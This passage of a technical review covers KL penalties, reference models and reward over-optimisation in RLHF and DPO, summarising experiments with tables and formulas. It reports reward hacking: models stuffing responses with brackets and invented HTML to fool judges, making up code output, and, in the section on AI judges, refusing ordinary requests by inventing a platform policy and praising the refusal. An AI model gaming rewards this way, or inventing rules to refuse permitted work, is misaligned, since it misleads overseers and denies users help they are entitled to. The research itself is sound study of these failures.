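In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that if the reference follows an image generator too closely during training, the model can keep drifting from one update to the next and exploit the reward more. To limit this, they kept a moving reference but added a KL penalty towards a fixed pretrained model. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues likewise balance closeness to the supervised model against closeness to the current one.

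The KL formula shows why a second penalty helps. Let $\beta_0$ be the penalty strength towards the supervised model and $\beta_1$ the strength towards the latest reference. If every round reaches its optimum, the model after round $t$ is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{s_t r}$, where $s_0 = 0$ and

$$s_{t+1} = \frac{1 + \beta_1 s_t}{\beta_0 + \beta_1}$$

This sequence rises towards $1/\beta_0$ but never passes it. The fixed penalty therefore limits the total drift, and the moving penalty affects how quickly the model approaches that limit. With both strengths at 0.2, the exploit in the table would never exceed 0.015% of responses, however many rounds the developers ran, but admissions of ignorance would never exceed 23% either.

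### Label errors over several rounds

Without a fixed anchor, mistakes from one round become part of the next round's reference model. Fu and Xue (2026) studied this in *TPMM-DPO* with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and three rounds of DPO. After each round, the tuned model wrote new responses, a stronger reward model ranked them, and the researchers swapped the labels on a random share of the pairs. Standard iterative DPO used the previous round's model as the reference. Their method used a weighted blend of the current and earlier models, with weights learned from preference data.

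The table gives win rates against the supervised model in percent, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with blended reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, standard DPO improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of labels swapped, it improved in round 2 and then got worse. It also declined with 70% swapped, but that result is less informative because more training on mostly wrong labels should make any model worse.

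Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors accumulating through the reference model. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include a run that keeps the original supervised model as the reference throughout. Three rounds of training on noisy labels might have caused some of the decline even with a fixed reference. The blended reference also improved results by 6.9 points when no labels were swapped, so it does more than protect against label errors.

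### Penalties that fade

Developers can also keep the original reference model and weaken the penalty as training proceeds. *Gradient Regularization* tested a schedule of β/i in round $i$, which gives each round the same ideal optimum as resets do. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the schedule did better than a constant β but not as well as resets. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model close to the good region it found in the previous round, which a weaker penalty towards the original model does not do.

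Resetting the reference to the previous round's model also has a drawback. Training can change behaviours that the reward neither encourages nor discourages. A fading penalty still pulls those accidental changes weakly back towards the supervised model, while a reset makes them part of the new reference.

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO to rankings of several responses and adds a separate KL penalty, whose weight rises early in training and then falls to zero. The reference model still influences training after the penalty reaches zero, because the main loss scores each response by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

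### Correcting the reference margin

Updating the reference model changes its influence on every preference pair, including those it ranks correctly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower change, Hybrid-DPO, which ignores the reference model only when it favours the rejected response.

They want to fix a problem they call premature satisfaction. In terms of the tuned model's margin $m$ and the reference margin $m_{\text{ref}}$, the weight that DPO gives each pair's update, introduced earlier, is

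$$\sigma\big(-\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the tuned model's margin has risen to −1. The tuned model still favours the rejected response, but because it has improved on the reference by 2 nats, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.119.

Hybrid-DPO replaces $m_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$ and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. The weights for this pair become:

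| Tuned model's margin | DPO weight | Hybrid-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (start) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Replacing the reference model with a better one can still leave many preference pairs ranked wrongly. Yuan and colleagues measured the margins of three versions of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. Even the strongest version, which had already been through preference tuning, ranked about 45% of pairs wrongly. They did not adjust for response length, which probably accounts for some of these errors.

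To isolate the change, they trained the same supervised version of Llama 3 8B with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO. Both runs used UltraFeedback, the supervised model as the reference, and the same settings, including β = 0.01. AlpacaEval 2 compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Measure | DPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs | 55.9% | 60.4% |
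| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-adjusted | 24.3% | 28.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, unadjusted | 21.9% | 28.5% |
| Wins in direct comparison | 44.1% | 55.9% |

Hybrid-DPO did better on every measure, though the larger gain in the unadjusted win rate suggests that longer answers helped.

Premature satisfaction is less clearly the main cause of DPO's lower scores. At β = 0.01, an improvement of 2 nats reduces the DPO weight only from 0.5 to 0.495, and it takes an improvement of 200 nats to reduce it to 0.119. Hybrid-DPO also gives more weight, from the first step, to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 100 nats, the starting weight is 0.73 instead of 0.5. Some of the benefit may therefore come from this initial emphasis rather than from keeping updates large later on.

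In Yuan and colleagues' headline result, Hybrid-DPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four starting models. That version of the method also used an already preference-tuned reference model and required an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. In the Llama 3 tests, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, and the change to the reference margin alone accounted for 4.7 of those points.

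### When the label is wrong

Hybrid-DPO treats the label as right whenever it conflicts with the reference model. Suppose the reference model correctly favours an answer by 3 nats, but a careless rater picks the other one. The table of weights applies to this pair too, so DPO would reduce its updates early and might leave the correct ranking in place, while Hybrid-DPO would keep pushing towards the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise in such cases. Swapping a known share of labels, as Fu and Xue did, would show how much such errors matter.

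The risk is smaller if several people judge each pair. Suppose the reference model favours the worse response by $c$ nats, a share $a$ of raters prefers the better one, and the dataset includes every rater's verdict. Hybrid-DPO then sets the reference margin to zero for verdicts that contradict the reference model but keeps it at $c$ for verdicts that agree. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the share of raters that Hybrid-DPO needs to reverse the ranking:

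$$a > \frac{\sigma(\beta c)}{\sigma(\beta c) + \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

With Hybrid-DPO, about 66% of raters must agree to overcome a reference model error of 30 nats at β = 0.1, compared with the 95% calculated earlier for DPO. The threshold never exceeds two-thirds, however large the error. It also applies when the reference model is right, so a few careless raters wouldn't overturn a correct ranking. But most preference datasets record only one verdict per pair, so only what the model learns from similar pairs can offset a mistaken verdict.

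The calculation also shows that Hybrid-DPO uses different reference margins for the same two responses, depending on which one the rater chose. No single reference model would produce both margins, so the equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty no longer holds.

### Dropping the reference model

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, removes the reference model from every pair. Its loss is

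$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. Dividing by length makes short and long responses easier to compare. Suppose a four-token reply has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and a 200-token answer has an average of −1.5. Their total log-probabilities differ by 298 nats, but their averages differ by only 1.

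SimPO's target margin, γ, takes over part of the reference model's role. If both responses have 200 tokens, β is 2 and γ is 1, the expression inside the sigmoid is $0.01(m - 100)$, which matches the DPO loss with β at 0.01 and a reference margin of 100 nats. SimPO in effect replaces the supervised model's margin with one that always favors the response labeled as better and is the same size for all responses of a given length. Like Hybrid-DPO, it treats every label as correct.

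ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne also introduced in 2024, combines supervised training and preference tuning in one stage. No separate supervised model exists to serve as a reference. For one pair, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and λ sets the weight on the comparison. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred response. This partly replaces a reference model by anchoring training to the preferred responses in the dataset instead of to an earlier model. If those responses contain confident guesses, the model learns to imitate them, as it would in supervised training.

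Yuan and colleagues added a similar imitation term to DPO and tested five weights for it. The best weight raised the length-adjusted win rate from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the unadjusted rate at 21.9%. This suggests that imitation adds little when DPO already has a reference model, but it doesn't show how much ORPO depends on imitation.

SimPO has no imitation term, and its loss doesn't directly restrict responses outside the dataset. With enough training, a model could rank every recorded pair correctly and still produce mostly nonsense, as in Zhang and Ranganath's example. But SimPO usually starts from a model that has already had supervised training, and developers limit how far it moves from that starting point. Yuan and colleagues used small learning rates and a single pass through the data.

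The starting model therefore still acts as an anchor, but its strength depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps rather than on β. SimPO outscored DPO in most of the reported comparisons, although these included only two values of β for DPO. A flaw in the supervised model can survive this training too if the updates are too small or too few to correct it.

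## Whether the penalty protects against faulty feedback

Because the starting model acts as an anchor even without a KL penalty, it is hard to tell what the penalty adds when the feedback is wrong. Several teams have varied β in reinforcement learning while measuring true quality separately from the training reward. Some found that the penalty prevented a collapse, and others that it made no difference.

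### Learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller reward models on those labels and used them to tune a language model with PPO. Since the gold model could score any response, the team could see when the smaller models' scores stopped tracking the gold scores.

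Without a penalty, the gold score rose and then fell. Its improvement over the supervised model followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the supervised model, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best distance, $d^*$. At $k$ times that distance, the improvement is $k(1 - \log k)$ times the maximum, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. A run that stops at a quarter of the best divergence gets 85% of the maximum improvement. A run that reaches four times the best divergence gets 61%, and one that reaches about seven times gets almost none.

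The team then varied the KL penalty, using a language model and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping. The penalty did raise the reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score, so they left it out of their other experiments.

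They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. Even if it holds generally, the penalty could be useful. A developer without a gold score can't tell where the peak is, and going far past it appears from the curve to be worse than stopping well short. A penalty limits how far an unattended run can go, although the developer still has to choose β without knowing where the peak is.

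### Anchoring without a penalty

A simplified model of training shows why a penalty and a short run can look alike. Suppose each update multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, where η is the step size and $r$ the reward. After $n$ updates,

$$\pi_n \propto \pi_0\, e^{n \eta r}$$

This is the optimum of KL-penalised training with β = 1/(nη), by the same algebra as for reference resets. With η at 0.01, 1,000 updates correspond to a β of 0.1, and 5,000 updates to a β of 0.02. An unpenalised run would pass through the same models that progressively weaker penalties would produce. Gao and colleagues' result looks like this. Real updates don't follow this pattern exactly, because changing one response's probability also changes others.

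PPO itself discourages large moves away from a recent version of the model. Gao and colleagues point out that this also slows drift from the supervised model. They don't know why this restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

Training on the model's own responses also matters. Lambert summarises work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach high-scoring solutions close to the original model, even when more distant solutions score just as well. In their tests, using the model's own samples fully accounted for this. The further a model moved from the original on the new task, the more it forgot of its other skills, and the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Lambert also shows a run of the open model OLMo 2 7B with β at zero, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the divergence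 rose at first and then fluctuated.

So a run labelled "no penalty" still has an anchor, though a weaker one. Unlike a fixed penalty, this anchor loosens as training continues.

### Gains that early stopping does not explain

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the penalty against early stopping in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tuned Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm's instructions with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The reward models were trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 nano. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate on training prompts.

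Their own method, gradient regularisation, uses no reference model. It computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to steer the parameters away from regions where the reward changes steeply. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference responses, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano.

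| Method | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 points here, though it should have added little if it only did what early stopping does. Part of that gain may come from tuning, since the team reports the best of up to five penalty strengths and the unpenalised runs had no such setting to choose. The unpenalised runs also made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's restraint on drift from a recent version of the model had no effect. An explicit penalty may add more when little else restrains the updates.

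The team ran the whole process twice more for the 1.5B model, with new supervised and reward models. The penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the three runs, so the starting models mattered more than the choice of method. Gradient regularisation did best with the two weaker reward models, and resets did best with the strongest.

Resets had a larger effect in a second set of experiments, on summarising Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' design, a large reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Here it judged each summary by comparing it with a reference summary.

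| Model | Supervised | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Adding resets to DPO changed its win rate by less than 2 points in either direction.

For Pythia 1B, no value of β with a fixed reference matched resets at the same divergence from the supervised model. In one comparison, a fixed reference with β at 0.06 and resets with β at 0.3 reached similar training rewards after 1,200 steps, but resets gave a much higher gold score. The path training takes can therefore matter as well as the distance from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues did not see this effect when they varied only the penalty.

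Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the later part of each round. After the reward levelled off, the gradient kept shrinking and the reward model became more accurate on the responses the tuned model was then producing. Resetting as soon as the reward levelled off would have cut that part short.

### AI judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of training a network that outputs only a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such judges on general chat requests. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then tuned three language models on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

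Judges that gave a score without reasoning first were easy to exploit. Most tuned models eventually scored close to a perfect 9 with the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop but did not prevent it.

To test the KL penalty, they took the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, and trained Llama 3.1 8B with the penalty's weight β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They report similar exploitation at every setting. They also write that the tuned models could earn high rewards from the training judge when β was larger than 0.01. But a heavier penalty should make high rewards harder to reach, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller".

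Ackermann and colleagues got a very different result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their judge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, was given the correct answer and rated each response's correctness from 1 to 5. They also trained with a rule that checked the answer directly. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
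|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When trained with the judge and no penalty, the 1.5B model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. In the 0.5B runs, models filled their responses with brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. The penalty prevented the 1.5B model's collapse, but the model still finished 17 points below the one trained with the rule and the same penalty.

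The 1.5B figures appear to come from single runs. The team trained the 0.5B model three times with each method, and the penalty's advantage was only 3.5 points, which could easily be chance given standard deviations of 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it. But the team took β from earlier experiments without tuning it for this task, so the penalty might have helped more with a better setting.

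With the rule, the feedback was accurate, and the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's score by 7.9 points, far more than the variation between runs. The penalty probably did this by slowing training, because the optimum under the penalty would still favor correct answers. A correct answer received a reward of up to 2, and at β = 0.05 a reward advantage of 2 multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{40}$, enough to make it likely even if the original model almost never gave it. The 1.5B model, which already solved more than a third of the problems, lost only half a point.

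Accurate rules don't remove every problem with unpenalised training. On MATH, a harder problem set, the team trained a 1.5B model with a rule-based reward and no penalty. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularisation, it reached 16.2%. The team did not test a KL penalty on this task.

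### Why the judge experiments disagree

Liu and colleagues' judge was much larger than the one used on GSM8K, and it agreed closely with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Training still exploited it, so a weaker judge may not explain why unpenalised training failed so badly on GSM8K. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set is weak evidence of its accuracy on the unusual responses that emerge during training, and it doesn't explain why a penalty worked against one judge and failed against the other.

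The two papers' penalties are also on different scales, because Liu and colleagues divided rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses and Ackermann and colleagues did not. This division in effect multiplies β by that standard deviation. If the scores in a group had a standard deviation of half a point, Liu and colleagues' strongest penalty would subtract 0.05 points per nat, and a rise in score from 0 to 9 would outweigh 180 nats of drift. In the GSM8K experiment, the judge's contribution ranged over 2 points, which would outweigh only 40 nats at β = 0.05. The division also weakens the penalty as training proceeds, because the standard deviation shrinks when all the responses in a group score close to 9.

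A large enough β would have stopped the exploitation in Liu and colleagues' experiment, if only by stopping the model from changing. Their sweep shows that a β of 0.1 was not enough for that judge, but it doesn't show whether a higher value would have blocked the exploits while still allowing real improvement.

The two teams also measured true quality differently. One checked arithmetic answers, which are either right or wrong, while Liu and colleagues relied on another language model as the "gold" judge. Their own results show that such a judge can be fooled. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with a judge that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose along with the training judge's, even though the model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it replied that platform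 policy prohibited essays. This strategy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Those runs had no KL penalty. The original model would rarely refuse such a request, so refusing seems like something a penalty should discourage, but the sweep over β covered only the judge that didn't reason. The failure would have gone unnoticed in an experiment that used only the gold judge's scores, because the refusals would have counted as improvements.

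### When the model's confidence is the reward

Some developers have tried to do without judges by rewarding a model for confidence in its own output. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of confidence on programming problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the model became more confident. The researchers repeated the runs with a small KL penalty.

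| Measure of confidence | No penalty, peak and final accuracy | β = 0.005, peak and final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2%, 9.3% | 15.0%, 13.0% |
| Token entropy | 16.6%, 13.9% | 16.0%, 12.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1%, 13.9% | 15.3%, 14.2% |
| Probability disparity | 15.0%, 13.3% | 15.9%, 14.1% |

Final accuracy was higher with the penalty for three of the four measures, but the runs did not all end at the same step. For self-certainty, the penalised run ended at step 80 and the unpenalised one at step 200, so some of the apparent benefit may come from less training. For the other three measures, the penalty mainly changed how the model failed. Responses grew to the maximum length of about 8,000 tokens without the penalty and shrank to just over 1,000 with it. A model trained on the results of real tests kept its responses above 5,000 tokens and did not collapse, even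 with no penalty.

### Random errors

All of these rewards have systematic errors, meaning errors that depend on what the response contains. A model can learn to trigger these errors repeatedly, unlike random errors, which affect correct responses, or incorrect ones, regardless of what they say.

Random checker errors change the KL optimum in the same way as a larger β. Suppose a checker accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of incorrect ones. Correct answers then get an average reward of $t$ and incorrect ones $f$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to $J = t - f$, which is equivalent to raising β to β/J. If the checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, $J$ is 0.6 and a β of 0.1 acts like 0.17. With 40% reversed, it acts like 0.5.

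The same thing happens to preference labels. If 90% of raters prefer the better response and a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, the recorded majority falls to 74%. For a reference model that favours the worse response 20 to 1, the largest β that still reverses the ranking falls from 0.73 to 0.35. Random errors are therefore a reason to weaken the penalty when there is plenty of data. With little data, the errors don't average out, and a learned reward model may treat some of them as real patterns, which again favours a stronger penalty. Fu and Xue's experiment with swapped labels compared reference models rather than penalty strengths, so it doesn't show how strong the penalty should be.

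*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of training with a checker that makes random errors. The theory predicts that wrong answers die out when $J$ is positive and take over when $J$ is negative. Random errors should therefore mainly slow learning as long as the checker is better than chance.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found something similar when they trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. They randomly selected groups of responses to the same problem and reversed all the test results in each selected group. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score on held-out problems was within 1 point of the 89.0 from error-free training, although the uncertainty allows a loss of almost 3 points. With 30% reversed, the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially.

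They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1, compared with 90.0 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4, then fell to 65.2 while the judge's ratings kept rising. They did only one run with each judge, but the decline resembles exploitation of the judge much more than the slow learning that random errors cause.

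### Systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted specific errors in a checker for sums of decimal numbers. Rejecting correct answers because of their format only delayed learning, since the model could switch to another format. Even rejecting every correct answer in English only delayed it longer. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words.

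Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, it soon accepted nearly everything the model wrote, and progress stopped. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model opened with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off below the accuracy reached with error-free training. When it accepted any response containing "python", the model wrote code, made up its output, and fell to almost zero accuracy.

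To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how often each trigger phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they appeared in worse responses and to a plateau if they appeared in better ones. Rare phrases that appeared in worse responses tended to disappear, because correct answers earned the same reward and training reinforced those instead.

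The checker's overall error rate did not predict the outcome well. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. It made only some of the errors that a checker accepting near misses on both sides would make, but it led to worse results.

These experiments varied the errors but not the KL penalty. Under the KL formula, though, if a checker gives full reward to both correct answers and answers containing a trigger, the optimal model produces the two in the same ratio as the supervised model did. The table shows the result at β = 0.1 for three prompts, assuming that every response with the trigger is wrong.

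| Supervised model: correct answer | Supervised model: trigger | Tuned model: correct answer | Tuned model: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 14% |
| 18% | 10% | 64% | 36% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 91% |

Without a penalty, the objective scores correct answers and the trigger equally, so training may end with either. Even a weak penalty favours whichever the supervised model produced more often. It therefore preserves correct answers on the first prompt, where the supervised model is usually right, but makes the trigger dominant on the third, where the model is usually wrong. Lowering β further changes almost nothing, because the other wrong answers have already nearly disappeared.

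Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the harm from errors that caused a plateau, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger phrase but learned to give correct answers along with it.

Planted triggers may be harsher than the errors real checkers make. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with real but incomplete sets of software tests and found that wrongly accepted programs did not become more common. The tests still distinguished right from wrong on average, so the result fits the theory of Rad and colleagues. But in one run, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

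Gradient regularisation may protect less against errors like these, because it works by avoiding steep changes in reward. A checker that accepts every response in a broad category gives a high reward throughout that category, so there are no steep changes to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong, although they did not see this happen.

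### What developers do now

Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the recent open models trained without the penalty. Lambert says the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement. His own team tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents to operate a computer through text commands. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

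Sources disagree about whether Kimi K2's training used the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues write that its developers kept it for stability, while Lambert says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 used neither a penalty nor a reference model.

Lambert gives two reasons for the change. First, rewards that check an answer directly are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models, so there is less to protect against. Second, in long tasks with many rounds of tool use, the more urgent problem is a mismatch between the model being trained and the slightly different version that produced the responses. In TMax, instability grew once tasks ran past ten turns and was absent below five. To address the mismatch, several recent methods skip updates on tokens where the two versions differ too much.

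This anchors the model to a recent version of itself. Limiting the disagreement between the two keeps each update small, but nothing pulls the model back towards its supervised starting point. These choices also come from tasks where a program can check the result, so they are weaker evidence about chat, where the feedback still comes from a learned reward model or an AI judge. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out for chat too because it didn't improve their results, but their models learned to exploit the judges.

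### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would use maths or programming problems with reliable answers, so that researchers could measure quality without relying on another model. They would train the same supervised model with three kinds of feedback: accurate, randomly wrong, and wrong in ways a model can exploit. The exploitable errors should vary in how often the supervised model triggers them, from one response in ten to one in ten thousand. On some problems, the supervised model should usually give the same wrong answer, so that researchers can use the same runs to measure both how well the penalty protects the model and how much it locks in the model's flaws.

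With five penalty strengths, including zero, and five repetitions of each, the experiment would take 75 runs. Each strength would need its own learning rate, because a penalty that only slows training could otherwise look harmful, as it may have on GSM8K. Every run should continue well past the point where true accuracy peaks.

The researchers would then compare accuracy at equal divergence, at the end of training, and at the checkpoint a developer would choose. The developer needs outside information to make that choice, because Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during training is not enough, in general, to detect wrongly accepted answers. They propose audits that check whether some of the responses are truly correct. A small audit at each checkpoint would show the developer when to stop training.

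If penalised and unpenalised models are equally accurate at equal divergence, Gao and colleagues' result holds more widely, and developers could replace the penalty with audits and early stopping. If the penalised models are still better at the checkpoints selected through audits, the penalty provides protection that early stopping can't.

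## What happens to DPO models as the penalty is weakened

DPO trains no separate reward model, so a tuned model can't learn to exploit one's errors. It can still learn unintended patterns from its preference pairs, and β, the strength of the penalty, affects how far it moves from the supervised model as it does. Several teams have trained the same model at different β values to see whether a weaker penalty improves its answers or only changes them more.

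### Rankings keep improving after answers get worse

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained each of two supervised 7-billion-parameter models, Tulu 2 and one from the Mistral family, on UltraFeedback for three epochs (passes through the data). At each β they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on the 804 instructions of AlpacaEval 2, and the ranking accuracies are for held-out pairs.

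| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

Both models did best with a penalty weaker than 0.1, the value the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 used. Below the best value, they deteriorated quickly. At β = 0.005, the Tulu model no longer wrote usable text, yet it ranked far more pairs correctly than at any setting where its answers were good.

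The supervised Mistral model ranked 56.5% of the pairs wrongly. DPO corrected more of these errors when the penalty was weaker, as the reversal threshold predicts. After subtracting any new errors, it corrected about a tenth at β = 0.1, three-tenths at 0.01 and almost half at 0.005. But the Mistral model gave its best answers when it still ranked about 40% of pairs wrongly.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often tuning moved the model's margin in the right direction from the reference margin. When β was lowered from 0.1 to 0.005, this share rose from 72% to 77% for Mistral and fell from 77% to 75% for Tulu. So β had little effect on which response the model learned to favour more than before, and mainly affected how far the model moved.

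The location of the peak is uncertain. With 804 instructions, sampling error is about 1.3 points at a score of 16, so we can't tell whether a β of 0.01 or 0.02 is better for Mistral. A smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, scored 4.82 before DPO and between 4.75 and 5.89 at five values of β from 0.1 to 0.005. Those differences are mostly within sampling error. At 0.001 it also degenerated.

### A few tokens change enormously

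Liu and colleagues compared the probability of each token under the tuned and reference Mistral models to see what goes wrong at small β. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, but a small share changed drastically, and that share grew as β fell. A drop of 10 in a token's average log-probability makes it about 22,000 times less likely.

Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which stops a response, lost the most probability. It lost more at smaller β, and the models wrote longer answers.

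DPO's loss can't prevent such extremes, because it depends only on the total log-probability of each response. A change of 10 nats in one token, which could leave a model unable to stop writing, counts the same as a change of 0.05 nats in each of 200 tokens, which might be barely noticeable. Liu and colleagues suspect that these extremes partly explain why DPO is so sensitive to β.

### Removing or replacing the reference model

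If the supervised model limits what DPO can achieve, a loss without it might do better. Liu and colleagues tried two alternatives on the Mistral model. The first drops the reference margin from the DPO loss. They prove that this corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output instead of the KL penalty, which is equivalent to using a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. The second keeps the supervised model as the reference but leaves out the prompt, so the reference probability reflects only how likely the response is on its own.

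| Reference in the loss | Best β | Score | Ranking accuracy | Length relative to the supervised model's answers |
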